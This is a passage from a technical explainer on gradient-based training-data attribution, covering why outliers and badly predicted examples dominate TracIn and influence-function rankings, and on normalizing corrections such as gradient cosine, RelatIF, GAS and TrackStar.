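# Outlier and gradient-norm bias in gradient-based training-data attribution

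## How gradient scores work and how one example can top every ranking

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a machine-learning model's behaviour on one particular input. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "dog", and an engineer wants to know which of the fifty thousand photographs in its training set pushed it towards that answer. The photograph being classified is the test input, which people who work on language models usually call the query.

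Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how a model's predictions would change if it had never seen a particular training example. Retraining the model without that example would answer this directly. The leave-one-out effect of example i is the loss on a test input after retraining without i, minus the loss before, where loss measures how badly the model predicts an example. If the loss goes up, example i was helping the model predict the test input. Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), traces the idea to Cook and Weisberg's statistics book *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982), where it is called case deletion diagnostics.

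Retraining without each example in turn also takes a lot of computation, because a training set of n examples requires n + 1 trained models. Even that may not be enough. Two training runs on identical data can produce models with different predictions, so measuring one example's effect requires averaging over many runs. Researchers therefore mostly estimate the effect from gradients, which they can compute without retraining. However, gradient-based scores are known to sometimes rank the same few training examples highest for almost any test input. The formulas show how this happens.

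### From one training step to a score

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For a classifier or a language model, the loss on an example is usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The loss gradient of training example i, written g_i, is the vector of derivatives of its loss with respect to each parameter. It points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, and its length, the gradient norm ||g_i||, measures how steep that rise is. The test input's loss gradient is written g_test.

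Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, moves the parameters a little way against the gradient. A step on example i changes them by −η g_i, where η is the learning rate, a small positive number. Since g_test describes how the test loss responds to any small change in the parameters, the step lowers the test loss by approximately η times

g_test · g_i

This dot-product score approximates, up to the factor η, how much one small training step on example i would reduce the test loss. The score is positive for helpful examples and negative for harmful ones.

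TracIn adds such steps up over a whole training run. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from an ideal quantity. For each step that used example i, they record how far the test loss fell, and they sum these falls. If every step uses a single example, the ideal scores of all the training examples add up exactly to the total fall in test loss between the start and the end of training. Computing this would mean replaying the entire run with the test input already in hand, so they replace each fall by its dot-product estimate and evaluate the gradients only at checkpoints, the copies of the parameters that engineers save along the way:

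TracIn(i, test) = Σ_k η_k (g_test · g_i), with both gradients taken at checkpoint k

TracIn thus approximates the total reduction in test loss caused by training on example i. Pruthi and colleagues checked the dot-product approximation on a small network for MNIST, a standard handwritten-digit dataset. For 100 random test inputs, the estimated and actual changes in loss per step had a correlation of 0.978. This supports the approximation for single steps on a small model, but it does not test the checkpoint shortcut, which assumes that the run visits each example once between consecutive checkpoints.

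The influence function starts from the finished model. Give example i slightly more weight in the training objective, train to the end again, and ask where the best parameters would move. Koh and Liang took the answer from classical statistics. To first order, the parameters move in the direction −H⁻¹ g_i, where H is the curvature matrix: the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the average training loss, or the Fisher information matrix that often stands in for it. The effect on the test input follows by the chain rule:

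influence(i, test) = g_test · H⁻¹ g_i

Koh and Liang's formula has a minus sign in front, so a positive score means a rise in test loss. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) reverses the sign so that positive means helpful, and the formula above uses the same convention. Removing an example amounts to changing its weight by −1/n, so the influence function divided by n approximates the leave-one-out effect.

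Koh and Liang describe the inverse of H as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal of example i. If g_i points in a direction along which the other examples hardly vary, the parameters can move that way without raising the loss on those examples much, so the influence is larger.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that TracIn leaves this term out. The two scores also estimate different things. For example, if the training set contains two copies of a photograph, deleting one is likely to change nothing, so the leave-one-out effect of each is close to zero. But TracIn credits both copies, because both helped lower the loss.

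With logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, trained on MNIST, Koh and Liang found that the changes in loss predicted by the influence function closely matched the actual changes after retraining for the 500 training points with the largest scores. The derivation assumes a strictly convex loss, with a single lowest point, and a model that has reached that point. Deep networks usually meet neither condition. Hammoudeh and Lowd gather later results in which the network's depth and width, and even the choice of test input, weaken the match with retraining. They also report an argument by Bae and colleagues that for deep networks the formula approximates a different quantity, roughly the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's predictions close to their original values.

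### One outlier, two test inputs

Any dot product splits into three factors:

g_test · g_i = ||g_test|| × ||g_i|| × cos(angle between them)

The last factor, the gradient cosine, depends only on the directions of the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. For a single test input, ||g_test|| multiplies every training example's score equally, so it cannot change the ranking. The norm of the training gradient can change the ranking because it differs from one example to the next.

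At a single checkpoint, the norm of the test input's gradient does not affect how training examples rank, because it scales all their scores equally. TracIn sums scores over several checkpoints, and the norm differs between them, so a checkpoint where the model predicts the test input badly gets more weight. This can change the ranking.

A model with two parameters is enough to show the consequence. Suppose two typical training examples have gradients a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and an outlier has gradient (6, 8), which has length 10. Two test inputs, q1 and q2, have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a matches q1 exactly and b matches q2.

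| Training example | Gradient | Norm | Score for q1 | Score for q2 | Score on itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | (6, 8) | 10 | 6 | 8 | 100 |
| a | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The outlier ranks first for both q1 and q2, although they have nothing in common and each has a perfect match in the training set that scores 1. The outlier's gradient is about 53 degrees away from q1 and 37 degrees away from q2, so it is a mediocre match for either, but it is long enough to score above 1 for both.

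If the test gradient turns through the full circle, the outlier ranks first for about 171 of the 360 degrees and last, as the most harmful example, for another 171. It is at neither end of the list for only the remaining 17 degrees or so, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of test inputs. In general, an example with norm R outranks a perfectly aligned example with norm r whenever its cosine with the test gradient exceeds r/R, which is 0.1 here. Hammoudeh and Lowd write that gradient norms in real training sets can vary by several orders of magnitude. If the ratio is a thousand, an example with a cosine just over 0.001 outranks a perfectly aligned one.

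The problem remains when the curvature matrix is included. The influence function is also a dot product, between g_test and the vector H⁻¹ g_i, so the length of that second vector now affects the score as ||g_i|| did before. H is an average over the whole training set, so a lone outlier usually contributes little to it. If the outlier's gradient also points where few other examples' gradients do, Koh and Liang's point about resistance applies, and multiplying by H⁻¹ increases the outlier's lead over other examples. Barshan and colleagues plotted the effect for a linear classifier on points in the plane. For every test input in one region, the influence function ranked the same outlier as the most influential training example, and for all other test inputs it ranked one of five other high-loss examples first. They found the same effect on MNIST, where a single high-loss training image ranked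 first for several different test digits.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) explains that high loss and large gradients go together because the cross-entropy gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Pruthi and colleagues already corrected for the resulting bias manually in the paper that introduced TracIn. Before listing the training texts that most opposed one prediction of a text classifier, they filtered out the misclassified examples, noting that such examples have large gradients and score strongly for many different test examples.

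The self-influence of a training example is its score on itself, shown in the last column of the table. It equals ||g_i||², the squared gradient norm, for the dot-product score and g_i · H⁻¹ g_i for the influence function. Liu and Pruthi (2021) explain in *TracIn*, a plain-language introduction to the method, that self-influence is high when an example is mislabelled or rare, since either makes it hard for the model to generalize over the example. A globally influential example is one that ranks near the top for most test inputs. Barshan and colleagues distinguish this global effect on the whole model from an example's local effect on one prediction.

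Having a large self-influence and topping every ranking often occur together, but the first does not guarantee the second. If the small model had a third parameter, a training example with the gradient (0, 0, 10) would have a self-influence of 100, as large as the outlier's. It would still score zero for both q1 and q2, because neither test input depends on the third parameter. To top every ranking, an example needs a long gradient that has some overlap with the gradients of most test inputs.

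### What statisticians knew, and what users want

Statisticians described this behaviour decades before anyone applied it to neural networks. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied essentially the first derivative of an estimator to see how sensitive the estimate is to small disturbances in the data. The influence function takes its name from this work. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a way to measure each data point's contribution to a least-squares fit. Cook and Weisberg, in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, later called it well known that a few cases can strongly influence such a fit, which may then reflect the oddities of those cases more than the overall relationship.

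A single outlier can shift a least-squares line by any amount. Hammoudeh and Lowd reproduce a classic illustration in which most of the points lie along the line y = 2x and one outlier sits at x = 5, y = 1.2. Including the outlier in the fit moves the line so far that it predicts all of the training points poorly.

In that setting the outlier's high score is correct, because the point moved the line and changed every prediction. Whether an outlier at the top of a ranking is a fault therefore depends on what the reader wanted from the ranking.

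Some readers want an explanation of a single prediction. Barshan and colleagues had them in mind when they objected that the same unusual, high-loss examples turn up for very different inputs, which does little for a user's confidence in the model. In the table above, a user who asks about q1 and then q2 gets the same answer twice and learns nothing about how the two differ. Researchers with this goal tend to treat the gradient norm as a contaminant. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), a paper on image generators, calls the norm a "nuisance quantity" for ranking training samples by their relation to a query. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) aim for a score that credits examples for reducing the model's uncertainty about a query, and not for label noise.

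An engineer cleaning a dataset wants nearly the opposite, a list of the strangest and worst-predicted examples. Barshan and colleagues grant that overlapping high-loss examples may be what someone debugging a model needs. The engineer may not need a test input, since self-influence alone ranks the outlier first, with a score of 100 against 1.

A third use is to estimate, without retraining, how a prediction would change if the training data were different, which *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) calls predictive data attribution. For this use, the score should include the gradient's norm. One step on the outlier at a learning rate of 0.01 should lower the loss on q1 by about 0.06, against 0.01 for a step on the matching example a. Scaling the outlier's gradient down to length 1 would make this estimate wrong.

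Even so, a forecaster has reason to distrust the size of the outlier's lead. The dot product is a first-order estimate, and the part it omits grows with the square of the step's length. The outlier's step is ten times as long as a typical one, so the omitted part can be a hundred times as large, while the score is only six or eight times as large. The estimate is therefore least reliable for the examples it ranks highest. Hammoudeh and Lowd similarly write in their review of the field that gradient magnitude has a significant effect on training, but that the approximations in existing estimators often overemphasize it.

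## Why badly predicted examples have large gradients

The outlier in the two-parameter model above had a long gradient by construction. In a real classifier or language model, a long gradient comes mainly from the factor 1 − p in the cross-entropy gradient, which follows from how these models compute probabilities.

### From the loss to the length of the gradient

A classifier with V classes computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of class i, its probability is

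p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A language model does the same at every position of a text, with one class for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Write y for the correct class. The cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, which equals −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j). Its derivative with respect to z_i is p_i for a wrong class and p_y − 1 for the correct one, so the vector of derivatives is

p − e_y

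where e_y has a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 everywhere else. This vector is the residual, the gap between the prediction and the target. If the first of three classes is correct and the model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the residual is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1).

Its length depends almost entirely on p_y. The squared norm is (1 − p_y)² plus the squares of the wrong classes' probabilities, and those probabilities add up to 1 − p_y. Their squares sum to (1 − p_y)² if a single wrong class holds all of that probability, which is the most they can reach. They sum to (1 − p_y)²/(V − 1), the least possible, if the wrong classes share it equally. Therefore

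(1 − p_y) × √(V/(V−1)) ≤ ||p − e_y|| ≤ (1 − p_y) × √2

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* derives the same bounds. With two classes they coincide, and with a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens the lower one is practically 1 − p_y. For ten classes they give these values:

| Probability of the correct class | Loss | Norm of the residual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
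| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.011 to 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.53 to 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 1.04 to 1.40 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 1.05 to 1.41 |

If a model gives a probability of 0.01 to the recorded label of a mislabelled photograph and 0.99 to the label of a correctly labelled one, the first photograph's residual is about 100 times as long as the second's. The ratio is exactly 99 if the model spreads the remaining probability over the other labels in the same proportions for both. Self-influence grows with the square of the gradient norm, so the mislabelled photograph's self-influence is roughly 10,000 times as large.

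In the table, lowering the probability of the correct class from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the loss but hardly lengthens the residual, whose length can never exceed √2. Raising the probability from 0.99 to 0.9999 makes the residual a hundred times shorter. In a classifier, then, a few examples stand out largely because the gradients of all the others have shrunk towards zero. Squared error, the usual loss for predicting a quantity such as a price, puts no limit on the residual, so one extreme value can have a gradient of any length.

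The gradient that attribution uses is the derivative with respect to the parameters, so one more step is necessary. Suppose the last layer computes the logits as z = W a, where W is its weight matrix and a is the activation, the vector that the layer receives from the rest of the network. The derivative of the loss with respect to the weight linking input j to logit i is the i-th entry of the residual times the j-th entry of a. Squaring these products and adding them up gives

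||gradient for W|| = ||p − e_y|| × ||a||

The same holds for linear layers deeper in the network, with the residual replaced by the derivative of the loss with respect to that layer's output.

The cross-entropy gradient with respect to all the parameters is exactly 1 − p_y times the gradient of the negative log-odds loss, −log(p_y/(1 − p_y)), which some corrections use instead of cross-entropy. This factor pushes the gradient towards zero when p_y is close to 1. A bad prediction does not guarantee a large gradient, because the logits may respond only weakly to the parameters for that input. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* notes that a lower bound on the parameter gradient would need an extra assumption about this response.

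### The low-loss penalty

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, use the term "low-loss penalty" for the resulting tendency of gradient-based scores to rank confidently predicted training examples as uninfluential.

Their Theorem 4.1 covers models with a single output a, such as a two-class classifier or a model that predicts one quantity. If the loss is a twice-differentiable, strictly convex function of a, and is either monotonically decreasing or even (the same for a and −a), then an example with a lower loss than another also has a smaller derivative with respect to a, in absolute value. Logistic loss and squared error both meet these conditions.

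If the loss decreases as the output a grows, the example with the lower loss has the larger output. Strict convexity means the slope increases with a, and the slope of a decreasing function is never positive, so the example with the lower loss has the slope closer to zero. An even loss decreases until a reaches zero and is symmetric about that point, so the same argument applies to the distance of a from zero.

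With more than two classes, a higher loss does not always mean a longer residual. The loss depends only on p_y, while the length of the residual also depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability. Suppose the first of three classes is correct. Probabilities of (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) give a loss of 0.69 and a residual of length 0.70. Probabilities of (0.45, 0.275, 0.275) give a higher loss, 0.80, but a shorter residual, 0.67. By the bounds above, such a reversal can happen only if the two values of 1 − p_y are within a factor of √2 of each other, so it affects the order of examples with similar confidence but does not affect the hundredfold gaps.

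Whether the penalty is a mistake depends on the question. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (Geertsema and Geertsema, 2026) proves that a training example's influence on a prediction equals the example's residual times the prediction's sensitivity to small changes in the example's target (its label or recorded value). The identity is exact for squared error and logistic loss, provided that the gradient of the training objective is zero at the end of training and H has an inverse. To first order, deleting an example therefore has the same effect as replacing its target with the model's own prediction. If the model already gives the right label a probability of 0.99, deletion amounts to moving the target from 1 to 0.99, and almost nothing changes. The low score is correct for someone who wants to know what the model would do without that one example.

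Influence scores are badly wrong as predictions of what a different label would have done. Geertsema and Geertsema trained a classifier on 2,000 MNIST digits, made random changes to the training targets and refitted the model. Target sensitivities predicted the resulting shifts with an R² of 0.92. Influence scores had an R² of −0.20, which is worse than predicting the average shift every time. Geertsema and Geertsema do not consider this a flaw in the influence function, which is meant to measure only sensitivity to an example's weight.

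The penalty also makes scores misleading for groups of examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that closely related examples can keep each other's loss low. A model trained on a hundred near-identical photographs predicts each of them confidently, so each gets a score close to zero, even though removing all hundred might reverse the prediction. This matters for security because an attacker typically plants a batch of similar examples, which the model tends to learn quickly and predict with high confidence.

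### Activations, document length and layers

Two examples that the model predicts equally badly can still have gradients of very different lengths, because the gradient norm for a linear layer is the norm of the layer's input times the norm of the backpropagated error. In logistic regression on images, the gradient is the residual times the vector of pixel values, so a digit drawn with more ink has a longer gradient at the same loss.

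Koh and Liang tested which parts of the influence score matter, using a logistic regression that separates 1s from 7s. They compared reduced versions of the score with the full score, which had closely matched retraining in their other MNIST test. Without the residual, many training images whose full scores were close to zero got large scores. Without the inverse curvature matrix, every training 7 appeared helpful for a test image of a 7 and every 1 appeared harmful, because pixel values are never negative and so the dot product of two images can't be negative either. In the full score, many of the 7s were harmful.

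For a language model, a training example is usually a whole document, and its gradient is a sum of contributions from its tokens. If each token contributes a gradient of length 1, the summed gradient of a document with T tokens has length T when all the contributions point the same way, and √T when they are mutually perpendicular. A document of 10,000 tokens therefore has a gradient 10 to 100 times as long as that of a 100-token document, if the contributions align to a similar degree in both. Many implementations average the loss over tokens, which divides the gradient by T. The long document's gradient is then between a tenth as long as the short one's and equally long. So a summed loss biases the ranking towards long documents, and an averaged loss can bias it towards short ones.

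Each token's contribution to a document's gradient has its own factor of 1 − p. A page of serial numbers, digits or garbled text is hard to predict at nearly every position, so it should have a large gradient under either convention.

Gradient norm is also unevenly distributed across a network's layers. Hammoudeh and Lowd trained ResNet9, a small image classifier, to tell airplanes from birds. They simulated a backdoor attack, in which an attacker adds training images with a hidden pattern so that the model will mislabel test images with the same pattern. In the gradient of an attacked test image, the first convolutional layer and the final linear layer held more than half of the norm, though they contain only 0.04% of the parameters. By their calculation, a parameter in those two layers contributed on average over 2,000 times as much to the norm as one elsewhere. The layer with the larger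 share varied with the attacker's pattern.

This measurement used test inputs. As the previous section explained, the overall norm of a test gradient cannot change a ranking at a single checkpoint, but its distribution over layers can. The dot product is a sum over layers, and each layer's term is the product of the two gradients' norms in that layer and the cosine of the angle between them. If most of the test gradient is concentrated in two layers, the ranking mostly reflects how long the training gradients are in those layers and how well they align with the test gradient there. A training example that closely matches the test input in the middle of the network may never rank near the top.

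### What the inverse curvature matrix does to outliers

The influence function multiplies the training gradient by H⁻¹, which divides the gradient by a large number along directions where the training loss curves steeply and by a small number along flat directions.

Suppose the curvature is 4 along the first parameter and 0.04 along the second. A typical example has gradient (2, 0) and an unusual one has gradient (0, 1), half as long. Multiplying by H⁻¹ gives (0.5, 0) and (0, 25), so the unusual example's vector becomes fifty times as long as the typical one's. For a test input with gradient (2, 0.1), close to the typical example's, the plain dot product gives scores of 4 for the typical example and 0.1 for the unusual one. The influence function gives 1 and 2.5, so it ranks the unusual example first.

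Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues (2021), who studied a small neural network that recognizes quantum phases of matter, explain in *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* why influence functions are sensitive to outliers. Common examples tend to have gradients along steep directions, where the data constrain the parameters. Outliers may have gradients along flat directions, which are numerous in a trained network because the vast majority of the eigenvalues of its Hessian (the curvatures along its principal directions) are close to zero. They cite a simulation of one-dimensional regression, in which the training gradients lay along the steepest directions, and counts from deep networks, where the number of steep directions is roughly the number of classes minus one. This evidence supports the claim about common examples better than the claim about outliers.

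Multiplying by H⁻¹ amplifies the gradients of unusual inputs much more than those of familiar inputs with wrong labels. For example, a clear photograph of a dog labeled "cat" has a large gradient that points roughly opposite to the gradients of other dog photographs. Curvature is high along this direction, so H⁻¹ shrinks the gradient relative to gradients in flat directions.

The Hessian H offers little protection against wrong labels either. In Koh and Liang's formula for logistic regression, each example adds to H in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of its recorded label. This weight is 0.0099 both for an example predicted at 0.99 and for a mislabelled one predicted at 0.01, although the second has a residual 99 times as large. The mislabelled example's large gradient therefore comes with no extra curvature in H to offset it.

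### Residual and leverage

Linear regression separates these two ways of being an outlier exactly. The model predicts y as x · θ, and the loss is (y − x · θ)². The residual e is the error y − x · θ at the fitted parameters. The leverage of an example is

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

where the rows of X are the inputs of all the training examples. Leverage ignores the targets. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a textbook, describes it as a measure of whether an input is an outlier among the other inputs. It lies between 0 and 1 and averages d/n for d parameters and n examples, or slightly less with a penalty on large parameters, as *TICDA* (2026), a paper on attribution for models of tabular data, shows. With 10 parameters and 1,000 examples, a typical leverage is 0.01.

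The gradient of an example is −2e x, and the Hessian of the summed loss is 2XᵀX. Put into the influence function and divided by n, so that the result estimates the effect of deleting the example on its own loss, they give

self-influence / n = (−2e x)ᵀ (2XᵀX)⁻¹ (−2e x) = 2e²h

*Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) derives this formula. An example scores high if the model misses its target, if its input is unusual, or both. The plain dot product instead gives 4e²||x||², which grows with the size of the input whether or not other inputs resemble it.

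The two factors work against each other. *Influence Sketching* (2016) notes that a fitted line tracks extreme points closely, moving as they move, so a point with high leverage tends to end up with a small residual. By a standard identity, the residual equals 1 − h times the error that the model would make on the example if it had trained without it. Suppose that error is 10 units for each of three examples:

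| Leverage | Residual after training | Estimated rise in its loss if deleted (2e²h) | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 16.2 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 25 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.8 | 99 |

The influence function gives the lowest score to the example whose deletion has the largest effect. Computing the Hessian from only the remaining examples changes the formula to 2e²h/(1 − h), which raises the last estimate from 1.8 to 18, still far below the actual change of 99.

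The same failure affects scores for other test inputs. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) shows that deleting an example from a linear regression changes a test prediction by the influence estimate divided by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage. At a leverage of 0.9, the estimate is therefore ten times too small. In one constructed case, deleting the point with the highest leverage changed the test prediction most, but the influence function ranked a different point highest.

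For single deletions in linear regression, the influence function never overstates an outlier's effect on a prediction, and it understates the effect of the points with the most unusual inputs. If a high-loss point ranks first in this setting, deleting it changes the prediction at least as much as its score implies. The usual complaint that influence functions exaggerate outliers therefore has to rest on how they behave in deep networks, or on wanting to measure something other than the effect of a deletion.

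### The final model and the whole of training

The low-loss penalty affects scores from the final checkpoint more than scores summed over training, because differences in residual length between examples grow as the model learns. A ten-class classifier with random parameters gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so every example starts with a residual of length about 0.95.

Suppose that at four checkpoints the model assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.6, 0.95 and 0.99 to the label of a correctly labelled photograph, and 0.1, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01 to the label of a mislabelled one. The residual, 1 − p_y, is 99 times as large for the mislabelled photograph at the last checkpoint, but less than three times as large when summed over all four (3.82 against 1.36). With equal learning rates and activations, TracIn would favour the mislabelled photograph far less than a score computed from the finished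 model would. TracIn would still favour that photograph because, as Geertsema and Geertsema note, each checkpoint's term contains the residual at that checkpoint.

In Hammoudeh and Lowd's test with handwritten digits planted among photographs, scores from the finished model did up to ten times worse than scores summed over several checkpoints. They offer the same explanation for this gap. However, the test does not isolate the effect of using several checkpoints, because the methods also differ in other ways. For example, influence functions need an approximate inverse of H.

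Summing over checkpoints brings back the skew towards those where the test input's gradient is large. These tend to come early in training, when the parameters are still close to random, or wherever the model's prediction differs from its final one. At these checkpoints, the model has not yet learned what it will eventually rely on.

An example's score also depends on which training steps are summed. One version of TracIn counts an example only at the steps whose batch contained it. In the planted-digit test, the median loss of the planted images varied by seven orders of magnitude within a single pass through the data, so two identical images could get very different scores depending on when their batches came up. The checkpoint formula gives them the same score.

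A large network may also memorize a wrong label if training goes on long enough. The model then gives the mislabelled photograph's label a probability of 0.99, as it does for other photographs, and the gradient at the final checkpoint is as small as theirs. A score computed only from the final checkpoint could therefore rank the photograph at the top after ten passes through the data and near the bottom after a hundred. A score summed over checkpoints would still include those from before the model memorized the label, when the gradient was large.

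## Corrections that divide by the size of the gradient

An example can top every ranking because its gradient is long, so several corrections divide its score by either the length of its gradient or how far the example moves the whole model.

### Gradient cosine

The simplest correction divides the dot-product score by both gradient norms:

cos(g_test, g_i) = (g_test · g_i) / (||g_test|| × ||g_i||)

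Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, credit this score to Perronnin and colleagues' work on image retrieval (2010) and to Charpiat and colleagues (2019). They also work out what remains of the gradient in a linear softmax classifier, where each entry of the gradient is an entry of the residual r times an entry of the input x. The dot product of two such gradients factorizes into (r · r′)(x · x′), and dividing by the norms gives

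cos(g, g′) = cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′)

The length of the residual, which carries the factor 1 − p, cancels, as does the length of the input. The residual is negative at the correct class and positive at every other class. Two examples with the same label therefore have residuals whose signs agree in every entry, so cos(r, r′) can be negative only if the labels differ. This is why Hanawa and colleagues expect gradient cosine to favour training examples with the test input's label.

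With only two classes, every residual is (−s, s) or (s, −s), so cos(r, r′) is exactly 1 or −1, and the score is plus or minus the cosine of the two inputs. Once the labels are fixed, the trained weights have no effect on the score. This matters less for a deep network, where x in the last layer is an activation that depends on what the earlier layers learned.

For language models, gradient cosine is also the same whether the loss is summed or averaged over tokens, because the two gradients differ only by a factor of T, the number of tokens, which normalization removes. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explains that LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data, uses the cosine so that long answers do not dominate because of their gradient norm.

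In the two-parameter model from the first section, the outlier ranked first for about 171 of the 360 degrees of possible test-gradient directions. Gradient cosine ranks training examples by how closely their gradients align with the test gradient, so the outlier ranks first only in the 45 degrees where it is the closest match.

### RelatIF: equal changes to the model

The influence function changes every training example's weight by the same amount, which moves the model much further for an outlier than for a typical example. RelatIF, the correction proposed by Barshan and colleagues, instead lets every example change the model by the same amount.

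Each example starts with weight 1/n in the training objective. If the weight of example i changes by ε, then to first order the parameters move by −ε H⁻¹ g_i and the test loss changes by −ε × influence(i, test). One version of RelatIF limits the movement of the parameters:

maximize |change in test loss| over i and ε, subject to ||change in parameters|| ≤ δ

The proof assumes that both first-order formulas hold exactly. The change in test loss is then proportional to ε, so the best ε for each example is the largest that the limit allows. The parameters move a distance of |ε| × ||H⁻¹ g_i||, so |ε| can be at most δ / ||H⁻¹ g_i||. At that value, the test loss changes by

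δ × |influence(i, test)| / ||H⁻¹ g_i||

Since δ is the same for every example, it doesn't affect the ranking. Without it, and with the sign kept, the formula becomes

θ-relative influence = (g_test · H⁻¹ g_i) / ||H⁻¹ g_i||

The other version limits the change in the model's predictions. It applies when the loss is a negative log-probability, and it uses the Fisher matrix F in place of H. It requires the expected squared change in the loss to be at most δ², where the expectation is over training inputs with labels drawn from the model's own predicted probabilities.

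If the pair has gradient g, its loss changes by −ε g · F⁻¹ g_i. The expected square is

ε² × g_iᵀ F⁻¹ E[g gᵀ] F⁻¹ g_i

By definition, the Fisher matrix is E[g gᵀ] over exactly these random pairs. The middle matrix therefore cancels one of the inverses and leaves ε² × g_i · F⁻¹ g_i, which is ε² times the self-influence. So |ε| can be at most δ divided by the square root of self-influence, and the same argument as before gives

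ℓ-relative influence = (g_test · F⁻¹ g_i) / √(g_i · F⁻¹ g_i)

Barshan and colleagues add that this limit is equivalent to a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model and the re-weighted one. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

Both scores are cosines, up to a factor that depends only on the test input. θ-relative influence is the ordinary cosine between g_test and H⁻¹ g_i, the direction along which example i moves the parameters. ℓ-relative influence is the cosine between g_test and g_i under the inner product ⟨u, v⟩ = u · F⁻¹ v instead of the dot product. Hanawa and colleagues write the same quantity, with H in place of F, as the ordinary cosine between H^(−1/2) g_test and H^(−1/2) g_i.

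The choice of inner product matters because the ordinary one depends on how the model is parameterized. Suppose we express the first parameter of the two-parameter model in units ten times as large. The predictions stay the same, but the first entry of every gradient becomes ten times as large and the first curvature a hundred times as large. The outlier's gradient changes from (6, 8) to (60, 8), and its gradient cosine with q2 falls from 0.8 to 0.13. Its ℓ-relative influence stays the same because the changes in gradient and curvature cancel.

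### Renormalized influence and GAS

Hammoudeh and Lowd define renormalized influence by taking an existing score and replacing each gradient in it with its unit vector. Applied to the influence function, this gives

renormalized influence = g_test · H⁻¹ (g_i / ||g_i||)

This correction omits the test gradient's norm because that norm is the same for every training example. It divides by the training gradient's norm before multiplying by H⁻¹, whereas both RelatIF denominators include the curvature.

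They apply the same rule to the representer point method, which uses only the last layer. That method multiplies the derivative of the training loss with respect to the label's logit by the dot product of the two examples' activations. Renormalizing replaces the derivative with its sign. This removes the derivative's magnitude, 1 − p, but keeps the length of the activations, so a training example with an unusually large activation can still rank high for many test inputs.

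Their main method, GAS (gradient aggregated similarity), is TracIn over saved checkpoints with unit gradients:

GAS(i, test) = Σ_k η_k cos(g_test, g_i), with both gradients taken at checkpoint k

GAS also has to divide by the norm of the test gradient, because that norm changes from one checkpoint to the next. Suppose two checkpoints have the same learning rate and every training gradient has length 1. The test gradient has length 2 at the early checkpoint and 0.02 at the late one. Training example c has cosines of 0.1 and 0.9 with the test gradient, and d has cosines of 0.2 and 0. Without dividing by the test gradient's norm, c scores 2 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.218 and d scores 2 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.4. GAS gives c a score of 1.0 and d a score of 0.2.

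Hammoudeh and Lowd want this change because it shifts weight from checkpoints where the model has not yet settled on its final prediction to those where it already makes that prediction confidently. But GAS no longer estimates how much training on an example lowered the test loss. At the late checkpoint, the test loss is close to zero, so no training step could have reduced it by much, yet the cosine there counts as much as the one at the early checkpoint.

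The layer-by-layer version scales each layer's part of the gradient to length 1 separately. At a single checkpoint, the score is then the sum of the layers' cosines:

Σ_l cos(g_test in layer l, g_i in layer l)

Suppose a network has two layers, and every gradient has length 10 in layer 1 and length 1 in layer 2. One training example has a cosine of 0.3 with the test gradient in layer 1 and 0 in layer 2. Another has a cosine of 0 in layer 1 and 1 in layer 2. The cosine over the whole gradient is 0.30 for the first example and 0.01 for the second. Adding the cosines from each layer instead gives 0.3 and 1, which reverses the ranking. Normalizing each layer separately keeps layers with large gradients from dominating the score, but it also gives a layer with tiny, erratic gradients as much weight as any other.

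### TrackStar: unit vectors after curvature weighting

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, designed TrackStar to search the whole pretraining corpus of a language model with 8 billion parameters. It processes every training document and every query in the same way:

1. Compute the loss gradient, summed over tokens, for all parameters except the token embeddings.
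2. Divide each entry by √V, where V is the typical squared gradient for that parameter. Adafactor, the optimizer that trained the model, already keeps this estimate.
3. Multiply by a random matrix P, which compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers.
4. Multiply by R^(−1/2), where R is a curvature matrix built from the compressed gradients.
5. Divide the result by its length.

The score is the dot product of the two unit vectors:

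G = R^(−1/2) P (g / √V)

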